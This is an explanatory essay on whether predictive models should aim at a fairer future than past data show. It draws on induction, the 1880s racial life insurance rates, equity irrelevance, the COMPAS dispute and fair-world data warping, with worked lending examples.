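# Should Predictive Models Aim at a Desired Future That the Data Do Not Yet Show?

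## Why predicting from past data raises a moral question

A predictive model is a rule, derived from records of past cases, that estimates some outcome for each new case. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, life insurers to estimate how long a customer will live, and some American courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Decisions based on these estimates help shape the future, so where the past was unjust, a model can perpetuate the injustice even if every record is accurate. Some people therefore argue that models should aim at aspirational outcomes, meaning outcomes that these people think should happen but that present data do not show. The proposal is controversial, partly because an institution that disregards past data may lose money, and partly because people disagree about which future models should aim at.

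### From past cases to a decision

A bank can use a predictive model to help decide whom to lend to. Its analysts first choose a target, the outcome that the model should predict, which in this case is whether a borrower repays. They collect past loans and give each one a label, the recorded value of the target, either "repaid" or "defaulted". An algorithm then searches the labelled cases for a rule that connects the label with what the bank knew about each borrower at the time, such as income and debts. As the philosopher Ratti explains in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, the analysts hold some labelled cases back from this search and test the rule by comparing its output with their true labels. For a new applicant, whose label nobody yet knows, the rule gives a score, such as an estimated chance of repayment. The bank still needs a decision rule to turn the score into an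 action, usually a threshold above which it accepts people.

People who build predictive models make value judgements before they collect any data. A university that wants to predict "student success" has to decide whether success means good grades, staying past the first year or a high salary after graduation. In *Prejudiced Futures*, Bagattini and Shao (2025) use this example to argue that choosing a target means choosing which outcomes matter, and that different definitions can disadvantage different groups of students.

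Suppose the bank has 100 applicants from each of two social groups, A and B, and its model sorts them into two bands. In both groups, 90% of applicants in the upper band would repay, and 50% of those in the lower band would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the upper band | 75 | 25 |
| Applicants in the lower band | 25 | 75 |
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Applicants who get a loan | 75 | 25 |

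A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome, which here is repayment. The base rate is 80% for A and 60% for B. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit of money and a default costs it 4. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected profit on a loan is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, which is zero when *p* is 80%. An upper-band loan earns 0.5 on average and a lower-band loan loses 1.5. The bank therefore lends only to the upper band, which has 75 people in A and 25 in B, and expects a profit of 50.

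The score is statistically sound. It is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the applicants given a 90% chance of repaying do repay, in both A and B. Yet the bank accepts A's applicants at three times the rate of B's. It also turns away, on average, 12.5 of the 80 people in A who would have repaid, compared with 37.5 of the 60 in B.

The same pattern was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. According to Ratti, the news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool more often gave Black defendants a false "high risk" rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants in the same risk group reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Both claims can be true of a single score, as they are of the bank's.

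### What the past can license

The procedure depends on next year's applicants resembling last year's borrowers, and no amount of data can prove that they will. This is the problem of induction, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume in the eighteenth century. However many apples people have cut open and found to contain seeds, it is still logically possible that the next one has none. To predict that it will have seeds, a person has to assume that the world will not suddenly become very different. Ratti calls this assumption the uniformity of nature.

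In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow. His answer, the rule of succession, is that after *n* sunrises in *n* days the probability of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, gives the count as 1,826,251 recorded days, which makes the chance of no sunrise about one in 1.8 million. The calculation uses no knowledge of why the sun rises or what might stop it, and Binns argues that most modern prediction works the same way. A bank's model, for example, predicts default from the pattern of who defaulted in the past, without a theory of why people default.

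Uniformity alone is too vague to yield a prediction, because the future can resemble the past in many ways. Ratti gives the example of a rule for telling French bulldogs from Boston terriers by height and weight. Many rules will make equally few errors on the dogs already measured but disagree about the next dog. Analysts have to narrow down the rules by choosing which features to include, which algorithm to run and which kinds of error to count. Such choices can greatly affect individual predictions. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, trained models to predict incomes from US census data, some on one year of records and some on four. The models were about equally accurate overall, but for roughly a tenth of people, the predictions of the better-tuned models differed by 10% or more depending on which years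 were used. Höltgen and Williamson also point out that models trained on one year's data lose accuracy with every year that passes, so analysts can measure how fast the resemblance between past and future fades, but only afterwards.

Their larger claim is that a person has no "true" probability for a model to discover. If only three borrowers in the records share an unusual profile and two defaulted, this does not show that the next such applicant has a real two-thirds chance of defaulting. The 90% in the lending example likewise describes a band that analysts drew up, and other reasonable bands would give the same applicant a different figure. This weakens the defence that a lender merely reports each applicant's risk. The score can still be useful, because a lender needs a rule that works well on average.

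In biology the assumption of uniformity does little moral harm. Ratti's example is the use of machine learning to find the places on DNA where the copying of a gene begins. People, unlike those places, have plans for the future. Ratti argues that predicting a defendant's conduct from what similar people did ignores the defendant's own regrets, intentions and reasons, and so reduces the freedom to an open future. But every judgement about a stranger draws on experience of other people, as Höltgen and Williamson accept. A loan officer without a computer also relied on past borrowers. The objection must therefore be about which resemblances an institution may use to judge a person, and with what consequences, rather than about induction about people as such. Americans were arguing about that long before there were computers.

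### The life insurance dispute of the 1880s

In the 1870s American companies began selling "industrial" life insurance, small policies that working people bought for a few cents a week to cover a last illness and a burial. Prudential and Metropolitan Life, two of the largest sellers, at first charged Black and white customers the same. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) traces the change to March 1881, when Prudential's secretary, John F. Dryden, told agents that new policies for Black adults would pay one-third less for the same weekly premium and that premiums for Black children would rise. He gave "excessive mortality" as the reason. Metropolitan made the same cut to adult benefits later that year.

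Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, draw on Dan Bouk's history *How Our Days Became Numbered* to describe what followed. The insurers said that the policy was based on statistics, not racial prejudice. They cited the 1870 census and other records, which showed that Black Americans died younger, as one would expect so soon after slavery and amid continuing discrimination. The policy also fit a principle that actuaries still defend, which is that each policyholder should pay for their own risk so that nobody subsidises anyone else. But the insurers also claimed that the difference in mortality would last forever. Bouk calls this use of past data to assign a group to a fate "fatalizing".

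Frederick Hoffman, Prudential's statistician, supplied the theory in an 1896 study that attributed Black mortality to inborn racial traits. Heen notes, however, that his later work linked cancer and tuberculosis in the general population to social and environmental conditions. He was still making the argument in 1902, when the notice *Race and Mortality* quoted his view that "it would be the height of folly to grant equal rates".

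Black activists and their allies replied that the rates could change. They regarded the Civil War as a break in history, after which figures from the era of slavery were no guide to the lives of free people. They also argued that insurers owed their customers equality as "a matter of right", whatever the mortality tables showed. In 1884 Massachusetts forbade life insurers to distinguish between white and Black customers in premiums or benefits. The same law allowed rejected Black applicants to demand a doctor's certificate that the reason was health and not colour.

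Chasalow and Levy identify two questions in this dispute, one of fact and one of aspiration, that people often confuse when they argue about data. The factual question is whether the world has changed since the data were collected. If it has, the old figures are wrong about the present, and even someone who cares only about accuracy should want new ones. If it has not, the question of aspiration remains, which is whether the figures should stand for the future when past injustice shaped the present they describe and using them to set prices may help preserve its effects. The claim of right raises a further question, which is whether people may have an entitlement that outweighs a prediction about them, even one that is certain to come true.

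Later records partly support the activists, who were right that Black mortality could fall. A 1939 report to the state insurance commissioners, which Heen cites, found that it had fallen considerably over thirteen years. But white mortality had fallen too, and among industrial policyholders the Black rate was still 83% higher on average. This gap does not support Hoffman's belief in a permanent inborn difference, because segregation and poverty had also continued. But anyone whose case for equal prices depended entirely on the gap closing would have waited more than half a century.

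The mortality tables did not determine the prices either. Metropolitan's figures for 1911 to 1916 show that, at ages 35 to 44, the death rate for white men was more than 72% above that for white women, and the rate for Black men was 20% above that for white men. At ages 15 to 24, the rate for Black males was more than double that for white males. The industrial companies nonetheless charged men and women the same, and treated the white man as the standard risk. Insurers can base prices on many real differences in mortality, so accuracy alone cannot explain why they price one and ignore another.

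The laws achieved less than their supporters hoped. Six northern states had banned racial discrimination in insurance by 1900, but Bouk, in *The Requirements of Risk*, calls the victory shallow, because the insurers' reasoning that a difference in risk required a difference in treatment outlived the laws and eventually undermined them. Insurers could also easily avoid the laws by no longer seeking Black customers. They did so in the states that passed such laws, and Prudential did so everywhere, which limited the value of a right to an equal price.

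Metropolitan returned to equal premiums in 1894, after it began to require a full medical examination of every Black applicant, then went back to separate treatment when new tables appeared in 1907. It began equalising benefits permanently in 1948, when the gap in mortality was still wide. Heen credits pressure from the civil rights movement, the discrediting of racial science after the Second World War, and longer lives for everyone, which let companies bring Black customers' terms up to white customers' while cutting rates for all. The claim that Black customers had a right to equal terms mattered most in the end, and falling mortality made it cheap to meet.

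Barry and Charpentier (2022) conclude in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that some of the biases people now find in algorithms are older insurance controversies in a new form.

### Historical bias is not a mistake in the data

Two familiar faults can make data misleading. With a sampling error, the cases in the records differ from the population the model will be used on. Chasalow and Levy report that early Gallup polls probably included too few Black Americans, immigrants, women and poor people, partly because these groups did not match the pollsters' idea of a likely voter, and that the 1948 presidential election exposed the problem. Lenders face a version of this error because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. With a measurement error, the records cover the right people but their outcomes are mislabeled. Binns gives the example of an employer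 that measures job performance by managers' reviews when the managers underrate women.

Chasalow and Levy adopt an earlier definition of historical bias as "a normative concern with the world as it is", which applies even when sampling and measurement are perfect. Suppose group B has fewer upper-band applicants because employers long kept its members out of steady jobs. The records of B borrowers who defaulted and the 60% base rate are then accurate, but they reflect the effects of that injustice. Better data fixes the other two faults, but here it would only make the model reproduce those effects more exactly.

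In practice, it can be hard to tell whether data mismeasure a person or accurately record the effects of an injustice. Binns also considers a woman who has a weaker qualification because the college that awarded it was biased. If she knows as much as a man with a better qualification, hers understates her knowledge, and an employer that wants accurate predictions should correct for it. If the college taught her less, the qualification is accurate and the injustice was in her education. Much of the disagreement about particular models is about which of these happened, and the records alone seldom show which. Saying what she would have achieved at a fair college means describing a situation that never existed. Binns regards that as a political act as well as causal reasoning.

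### Where an aspiration can enter

People who want a model to serve a better future can intervene at three points, with quite different effects.

They can change the target or the training data. The bank might alter its records to show how B's members would have repaid if employers had treated them fairly, and train the model on those. The score would then describe that imagined world, and the bank could no longer check it against actual repayments or use it to estimate what a loan is likely to earn. The life insurers did something related around 1961, when they replaced separate standard and substandard mortality tables with a single "race-merged" one. Heen reports that its makers started from the deaths of white policyholders and added safety margins, partly to allow for the racial mix of each company's customers.

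They can leave the forecast alone and change the decision rule. Massachusetts did this in 1884, when it let insurers keep whatever mortality tables they liked but barred them from using those tables to set Black customers' premiums. A bank could likewise keep estimating that lower-band applicants have a 50% chance of repaying, and lend to some of them anyway. It would know that its expected loss on each such loan was 1.5, and could argue openly about who should bear that loss.

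Or they can change the standard for judging a model once it is in use. A regulator might ignore both the score and the threshold and ask whether, after ten years of the bank's lending, more of B's members have reached the upper band. That standard comes closest to what reformers care about, but nobody can apply it when a model is first used. It also requires a different kind of forecast, of how loans affect the people who get them, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused the loan.

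People take four main positions on these choices. Some think models should forecast the world as it is, so that decision-makers know the facts, including unwelcome ones. Others think models should learn from a fairer world, an approach called fair-world training. A third group would judge predictions by the future they bring about, since people who act on a prediction can change the outcomes it concerns, an effect researchers call performative prediction. A fourth group thinks forecasts should not settle these decisions, because a person's claim to equal treatment, or to a future of his or her own making, does not depend on the forecast. A person can hold more than one of these views, as the campaigners of the 1880s did when they disputed the insurers' forecast and also denied that it mattered.

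## The view that models should forecast the world as it is

People can hold this view and still think the world is unfair. Some of its best-known defenders want outcomes to be more equal, and they think accurate forecasts are the best tool for achieving that. On this view, a bank's analysts should estimate as accurately as they can who will repay, and the bank, or the public through its laws, should then decide how much money to give up and for whose benefit. This keeps value judgments in the decision rule, where people can see and debate them.

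Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that only a whole decision system can be fair or unfair, because a forecast alone does not affect anyone. A COMPAS score, for example, harms a defendant only when a judge acts on it. The same forecast can also lead to different decisions. A lender that charges high interest can accept a lower chance of repayment than one that charges little, so adjusting a score to make one lender's decisions fair may not help another lender's applicants. The people who build a model often work in a different department or company from those who use it, and cannot know what decisions it will inform.

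### Rank first, then set the thresholds

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) formalize this argument mathematically in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They imagine a college admissions planner who cares about how well the admitted students perform and what share of them come from a disadvantaged group. She has to estimate each applicant's future performance from their record. They show that her concern for equality should not affect how she makes this estimate.

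Suppose the college has 100 places and the planner has provisionally given 30 of them to group B. With the shares fixed, she can only improve performance, so she does best by admitting the 30 members of B and the 70 members of A with the highest expected performance in their groups. If she used an estimate that ignored useful information, or one that someone had altered to make the groups look more alike, she might pick a weaker 30 or a weaker 70, and she could pick better ones only by luck. The same reasoning holds for any other split. She can therefore rank each group before she decides how to divide the places, and her concern for equality affects only how far down each list she goes. The more she cares about equality, the further she goes down B's list, which means a lower threshold for B.

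Her best estimate will often use group membership itself. If a firm's managers rate salesmen honestly but give every saleswoman the lowest mark, a model that leaves out sex will underestimate the women's sales, because it has to give a rating the same weight for everybody. If the analysts include sex, the past sales figures show that ratings predict men's sales but not women's, and the model no longer lowers its forecasts for women because of their ratings.

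In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues call the result "equity irrelevance" and prove a more general version. Their planner multiplies each applicant's expected performance, *θ*, by a weight, *ψ*, that reflects how much she values good outcomes for the applicant's group. She admits people in order of *ψθ* until the places run out. If *ψ* is 1 for A and 1.25 for B, and the last place goes to someone with a weighted score of 75, the threshold for *θ* is 75 in A and 60 in B. Changing *ψ* would change the thresholds but not *θ*.

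This version also allows for bad records. If a firm has only biased performance reviews, the planner should still train a model to predict the reviews, then correct its output for the bias she believes they contain. She should discard the reviews only if she thinks they carry no information about real performance. The proof does not determine the size of the correction, which depends on her own beliefs about the bias.

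### The college admissions test

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea on data from a US government survey that followed a national sample of eighth-graders from 1988 until 2000. They limited the data to the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They used high-school grades, test scores and similar facts to predict whether each student's college grade average would fall below 2.75 on the four-point scale. They then simulated a college that admits half of these students.

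They compared three models. The first left race out. For the second, they adjusted the inputs so that Black and white students had the same average grades, test scores and so on. An analyst might do this in the belief that an unfair society caused the real gaps. The third included race. With each model, they ranked Black and white students separately and varied how many of each group the college admitted. The table shows the results when 14% of the admitted class would go on to have low grades.

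| Model | Black share of the admitted class |
|---|---|
| Race left out | 7% |
| Inputs adjusted to equal averages | 11% |
| Race included | 19% |

The third model did better because high-school records predict college grades differently for Black and white students. Some Black students whom the model without race put in the second-riskiest tenth moved to the safest tenth once race was included.

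There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. On the raw counts, 19% of the class is about 450 people, or nearly every Black student in the sample, and most colleges would not go that far. The survey also pools grades from many colleges, and an average of 2.75 is harder to earn at some than at others. But the case against leaving race out does not depend on the 19% figure, because the third model allowed a larger Black share at any given level of academic performance.

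Rankings of college applicants share the instability that Höltgen and Williamson found in income predictions. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) compared rankings from models trained on random resamples of the same data. A perfectly stable method would put the same 20% of applicants in the top fifth every time, but at most 9% of all applicants landed there consistently. Leaving out race made the results more arbitrary for most applicants.

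### A fairness rule that hurts the people it should protect

Many computer scientists instead write down a formal definition of fairness and require the model or its decisions to satisfy it. In *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues use screening for type 2 diabetes to show how this can go wrong. About one American in ten has the disease. Screening takes time and money, and earlier research suggested that it is typically worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used survey data on 18,000 adults to estimate risk from age, race and body mass index. If doctors screened everyone above 1.5%, they would test 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of white patients.

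Those rates violate demographic parity, which requires equal rates of acceptance across groups. To satisfy it without changing the total number of tests, doctors would have to screen the riskiest 85% of each group. The threshold would fall to about 1% for white patients and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients. This change would make no patient better off. A white patient with a risk of 1.2% would take a test that is likely to do more harm than good, and an Asian patient with a risk of 2% would not get a test that they could expect to benefit from.

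Leaving race out of the model causes similar harm. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 would get an estimated diabetes risk of 1.15% and would not be tested, although close to 2% of such patients have diabetes. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from.

Diabetes screening is an easy case for defenders of accurate forecasts because tests are not scarce and patients and doctors want the same thing. Even here, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that medical tools that use race might encourage belief in inborn racial differences, and that some people may think this harm outweighs the benefits. Frederick Hoffman's use of Prudential's mortality figures shows that this worry is reasonable.

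In their second case, an imaginary city has only $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and end up in jail. Its Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The most efficient plan gets 730 additional people to court and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. An even split gets 710 additional people to court. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 144 Americans, only 19% chose the most efficient plan, and the even split was the most popular answer. Both plans use the same forecasts of who will miss court. Because the forecasts are accurate, people can see that an even split means 20 fewer court appearances and decide whether to accept that.

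### The price of 20 loans

The bank in the lending example can calculate a price in the same way. Suppose it approves 20 of B's lower-band applicants, picked by lot because their scores are the same. Each of these loans loses 1.5 on average, so the bank's expected profit falls by 30, from 50 to 20. Loans to B rise from 25 to 45. On average, ten of the 20 new borrowers will repay, so the bank reaches 32.5 of the 60 people in B who would repay, up from 22.5. It pays 3 units for each additional good borrower. Shareholders, regulators and B's own members can judge whether that price is too high or too low.

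Suppose the analysts had instead raised the scores of B's lower band to 80%. The same 20 loans would appear to break even. The bank would still lose 30, but it would find out only as the defaults came in, and it could not then tell whether the loss was a deliberate sacrifice or the result of a bad forecast. Its finance staff, who use the scores to decide how much to set aside for defaults, would set aside too little. Loan officers who suspected an adjustment might also start to ignore the scores, a danger that Rambachan and colleagues note, citing Cowgill and Stevenson.

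People outside the bank can see the price only if the bank discloses its calculations, and a private lender may prefer not to. Rambachan and colleagues also model a regulator who oversees many firms and cannot tell which are prejudiced. Without disclosure, letting firms use another fact about applicants improves honest firms' predictions but also gives prejudiced firms another way to screen people out. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can catch a firm that departs from its own forecasts, and the best policy is to let firms use anything that improves prediction. Defenders of accurate forecasts who promise openness therefore rely on a disclosure law as well as a good model.

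Better forecasts can also reduce how much the bank must give up to lend to more of B's applicants. Suppose it began collecting rent payment records and found that 30 of B's 75 lower-band applicants had a 90% chance of repaying. It could lend to all 30 at its usual threshold and earn 15 more than before. Something similar may be possible on a large scale in criminal justice. Based on New York City's bail records, releasing defendants in order of forecast risk, lowest first, would cut the jail population by an estimated 42% without increasing missed court dates. Black and Hispanic defendants account for nearly 90% of the city's jail stays.

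### When the target is the wrong one

All of this assumes that the model predicts the right thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose people with complex illnesses for extra help. The tool, which affected millions of patients, predicted how much each patient's care would cost, since sicker people usually cost more. But at any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because access to care was unequal. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white people were more likely to seek treatment and so had higher bills than equally sick patients from minorities. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

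Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the bias, because the tool predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions a patient would have. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

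The repair brought the tool closer to the facts, though the case may look like a success for aspirational modelling. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the original problem as a mismatch between the target and its proxy. Patients' chronic conditions are part of the world as it is. In a fairer world where Black Americans had always had good medical care, many of these patients would be healthier, so a model trained on that imagined world would give them lower scores and send them less help than they need.

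Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, offer a way to keep such cases apart. They divide the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in base rates + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error

The hospital tool's fault was in measurement. But better data cannot remove the gap in base rates, and closing it takes changes in schools, workplaces or hospitals. In the lending example, the whole difference between 80% and 60% is a gap in base rates.

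The objection still weakens this view somewhat. Rambachan and colleagues themselves suggest that, in the hospital case, hospitals and insurers may have wanted to predict cost itself because they care about profit. On that reading, nobody mismeasured anything, and the dispute is about what the tool was for. Equity irrelevance cannot settle such a dispute, because the proof assumes that everyone already agrees on which outcome matters. Its defenders therefore have to accept that values enter into the choice of target and the decision rule, and can exclude them only from the estimate.

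The advice to use all available information is also less safe when the target is a poor proxy. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe work by Zanger-Tishler and others on models that have to predict cost as a stand-in for need. These models can forecast need better if analysts leave out demographics and past spending, which indicate access to care more than illness. In theory, a planner could keep this information and correct the output afterwards, but she would have to know how far cost understates need in each group, and a hospital that knew this would have little need for the proxy.

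### When the law forbids separate thresholds

American law often forbids what the planner does. An employer with sound evidence that women leave a job sooner than men may not favour men on that basis, and may not simply give women an advantage either. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The bank's 20 loans would raise a similar problem, because an applicant from A with the same 50% chance of repaying could complain that the bank had turned them down only because of their group.

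An institution that still wants more equal results then has to pursue them through the ranking. In *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006) show that when colleges want a racially mixed class but may not consider race, in the short run they give less weight to academic traits that predict performance and more to social traits that stand in for race. Using data from several selective colleges, they estimated that this reduces efficiency about as much as ignoring standardised test scores would.

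Defenders of equity irrelevance can answer that this is a drawback of the law, and that their approach helps to measure it. That is a fair answer to a legislator deciding what to permit, but it is less useful to an admissions office, which must obey the current law and for which a concern for equality does change the best estimator. Legislators may also have good reasons for the prohibition, such as distrust of officials who sort people by race. In that case the approach has less to offer, although an institution can still collect better information about everyone, as the bank did with its rent records.

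### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the bank's 50% figure for the lower band must come from a time when it lent more freely, or from another lender. Suppose employers have since opened steady jobs to B's members, and 80% of B's lower band would now repay. The bank would go on refusing them, and it could never discover the mistake from its own records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

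Past decisions can distort records in a group's favour or against it, and analysts who trust those records will misjudge the world. Rambachan and colleagues consider judges who are stricter with Black defendants than with white defendants of similar risk. The Black defendants these judges release will be safer, on average, than the white ones. If the judges used information missing from the data, a model trained on released defendants would therefore favour Black defendants, and more strongly the more prejudiced the judges had been. The opposite can happen in hiring. If a manager feels threatened by able women and hires only women who interview badly, the firm's records will understate how well women can do the job.

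In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) proposes that analysts in this position learn decision rules directly instead of training predictive models. The rules he studies are partly random, so an institution sometimes accepts people whom a fixed threshold would always refuse, and observes the outcomes.

People who want accurate forecasts can accept much of this, because missing outcomes make forecasts worse and are worth spending money to collect. If 80% of B's lower band would now repay, the bank should see about 16 repayments from the 20 additional loans. If the rate were still 50%, the chance of seeing 16 or more would be below 1%. Part of the 30 units would therefore have been spent on useful information. But the bank can no longer finish its forecast and then choose a threshold, as the planner did, because this year's threshold determines which borrowers'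 outcomes will be available for next year's forecast. In any one round of lending, the bank should still use its best estimate. Over several rounds, it has to set its thresholds partly for what it will learn, or it will continue to know least about the people it has refused most often.

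## The view that models should learn from a fairer world than the real one

Supporters of fair-world training think a model should estimate what each applicant would do if group membership did not affect anyone's prospects. In their view, even a correct forecast can wrong people by holding the effects of an injustice against them. Their aim differs from that of a bank that lends to some lower-band applicants to find out whether they repay, because the bank still wants its model to describe the world as it is.

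### Two meanings of "we're all equal"

Much of the vocabulary for this view comes from Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian's *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), which compares assumptions without defending any one of them. The paper divides a decision into three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities that a decision-maker wants to know about, such as a college applicant's grit. Nobody can observe these qualities directly. The observed space contains measurements that stand in for them, such as answers to a survey about grit or a score on the SAT admissions test. The decision space contains the results, such as offers and rejections.

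Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar results. Let *d* be the distance between two people, *D* the distance between their results, and *f* the procedure that takes each person to a result. Then, for small tolerances ε and ε′:

if *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ ε, then *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ ε′

A college sees only measurements, so it cannot check this without assuming something about the qualities behind them. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements preserve the real differences between people almost exactly. Under "we're all equal", every group has almost the same mix of underlying qualities, even if their measurements differ.

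The two worldviews support different procedures. A college should treat applicants with similar records alike if the measurements are sound, but give the groups similar results overall if the groups are equal. Friedler and colleagues show that each procedure produces errors under the other assumption. If the groups really differ, a college that forces equal results will reject some applicants in favour of less able ones. Following the scores when a test understates one group's ability carries that error into the college's decisions.

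Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, turn these assumptions into a criterion. A model amplifies a disparity if the gap between groups in its favourable results is larger than the gap in the quality that matters. In the lending example, A and B differ by 50 points in the share who get loans but by only 20 points in repayment rates, so even someone who accepts the repayment records as accurate has grounds to question the bank's lending. Someone who believes that the groups are equal will ask for demographic parity, which allows no gap in loans.

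"We're all equal" can mean two things. The first, which might be called the measurement reading, is that groups have the same abilities today and the records are wrong. Friedler and colleagues cite evidence that SAT verbal questions work differently for Black students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. The second, the aspirational reading, is that the records may be right, but groups perform differently because of things outside their members' control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school, and a college should treat them as equal anyway. Friedler and colleagues put both readings under one axiom because the mathematics is the same.

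The difference matters when someone checks the predictions. Suppose the bank believes that the groups are equal and so gives each of 50 lower-band applicants from B a 90% chance of repaying. If earlier lenders had wrongly recorded B's late payers as defaulters, about 45 of the 50 may well repay, and the bank has corrected its data. If the records were right, about 25 will repay. Only on the aspirational reading should a model aim at something that accurate data do not show, so evidence of bad measurement does not support that reading.

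### Building the fair world

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, give the most complete account of how models could learn from a fairer world. They start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. Since people differ in countless ways, a society has to decide which differences matter for a given purpose. Income may matter for a tax, and the chance of repayment for a loan. If *w* is a person's standing on the chosen measure, fair treatment is *s*(*w*), where *s* is a function that either never decreases or never increases as *w* rises.

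For a loan, *w* is a probability that nobody knows and that a model has to estimate. Call a person's chance of repaying in the real world *r*, and suppose two applicants differ in a single trait. Bothmann and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a bank could treat them unfairly:

- The treatment is descriptively unfair if the trait makes no difference to *r*, but the bank treats the applicants differently because its model gives them different scores. The model is wrong about at least one of them.
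- The treatment is normatively unfair if the trait is a protected attribute that does cause a difference in *r*, and the bank treats the applicants differently because of it. The model may be right about both, but society has decided that this trait must not count.

To avoid normative unfairness, they replace *r* with *f*, the person's chance of repaying in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world where protected attributes have no effect on the outcome, either directly or through factors such as education and income. Fair treatment is then *s*(*f*) instead of *s*(*r*). Deleting race from the data would not be enough, because a person's income and address would still reflect its effects.

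Nobody has data from the fair world, so analysts have to approximate it by altering real data, which Bothmann and colleagues call warping. The analysts first draw a causal diagram, with arrows from the protected attribute to everything it affects and from there to the outcome. They then work through the affected variables in order and give each member of the disadvantaged group the value found at the same rank in the other group. For example, a Non-White defendant might have more prior offences than about 5% of Non-White defendants of the same age. The altered record would show the number of prior offences at that same rank among White defendants of that age. Analysts also change some of the outcomes in the training data. They train and test the model entirely on the altered data and alter each new person's record before scoring it.

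In the lending example, 75 of A's 100 applicants are in the upper band. Mapping B's ranks onto A's therefore puts B's top 75 there too. Only 25 of them were there already, so the other 50 move up from the lower band and get a score of 90%. The altered records show 80 of B's 100 members repaying instead of 60. The bank now lends to 75 people in each group, and its scores imply a profit of 75 on the 150 loans, with 5 defaults among the 50 applicants who moved up. In fact 25 of those 50 default, and the bank loses 25 on the 150 loans.

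### What warping did to the COMPAS scores

Bothmann and colleagues tried the method on the COMPAS data. In their diagram, ethnicity affects a defendant's prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffends within two years. They altered only the records of Non-White defendants.

On average, predicted risk fell by 9.2 percentage points for Non-White defendants and hardly changed for White ones. The largest individual change was for a 63-year-old Non-White man, whose predicted risk fell from 83% to 30%. His altered record showed 15 prior offences instead of 23. But predicted risk rose for 24% of Non-White defendants, so the method does more than subtract a fixed amount from everyone in a group.

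The results for white defendants are a reason for caution. The predicted risk for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 prior offences fell from 94% to 53%, although nobody had altered her record. The method adjusts other defendants to match white defendants, so her chance of reoffending should be the same in the fair world as in the real one. At least one of the two models must therefore have been badly wrong about her. The immediate cause of the drop was that the altered data weakened the link between prior offences and reoffending, which reduced the model's weight on each prior offence from 0.15 to 0.05. Bothmann and colleagues offer the experiment as an illustration with a simplified diagram, and it would be unwise to treat it as more.

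### Accurate about which world?

Computer scientists often find that a model becomes less accurate when they make it satisfy a fairness measure. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that this depends on whether the model is tested on data from the real world or a fair one. They simulated 25 sets of credit applications. Each had a real version, in which a protected attribute affected people's debts, the size of their loans and their risk of default, and a fair version, in which it did not. They also altered the real data using two methods, rank-based warping and a program called fairadapt, which constructs a "fair twin" for each person. They then trained a model on each kind of data and tested it on data of the same kind.

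| Data used to train and test the model | Gap between groups in positive predictions | Gap in false positive rates | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 17.5 points | 21.8 points | 0.887 |
| Fair world | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | 0.897 |
| Real data after warping | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 0.893 |
| Real data after fairadapt | 1.8 points | 2.8 points | 0.886 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. By this measure, the models predicted outcomes in their own worlds about equally well, and both ways of altering the data removed most of the gap between groups.

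The fair world also removes the conflict behind the COMPAS dispute. An imperfect score can be equally reliable for two groups and have equal error rates in both only if the groups have the same base rate, and the fair world is defined so that they do.

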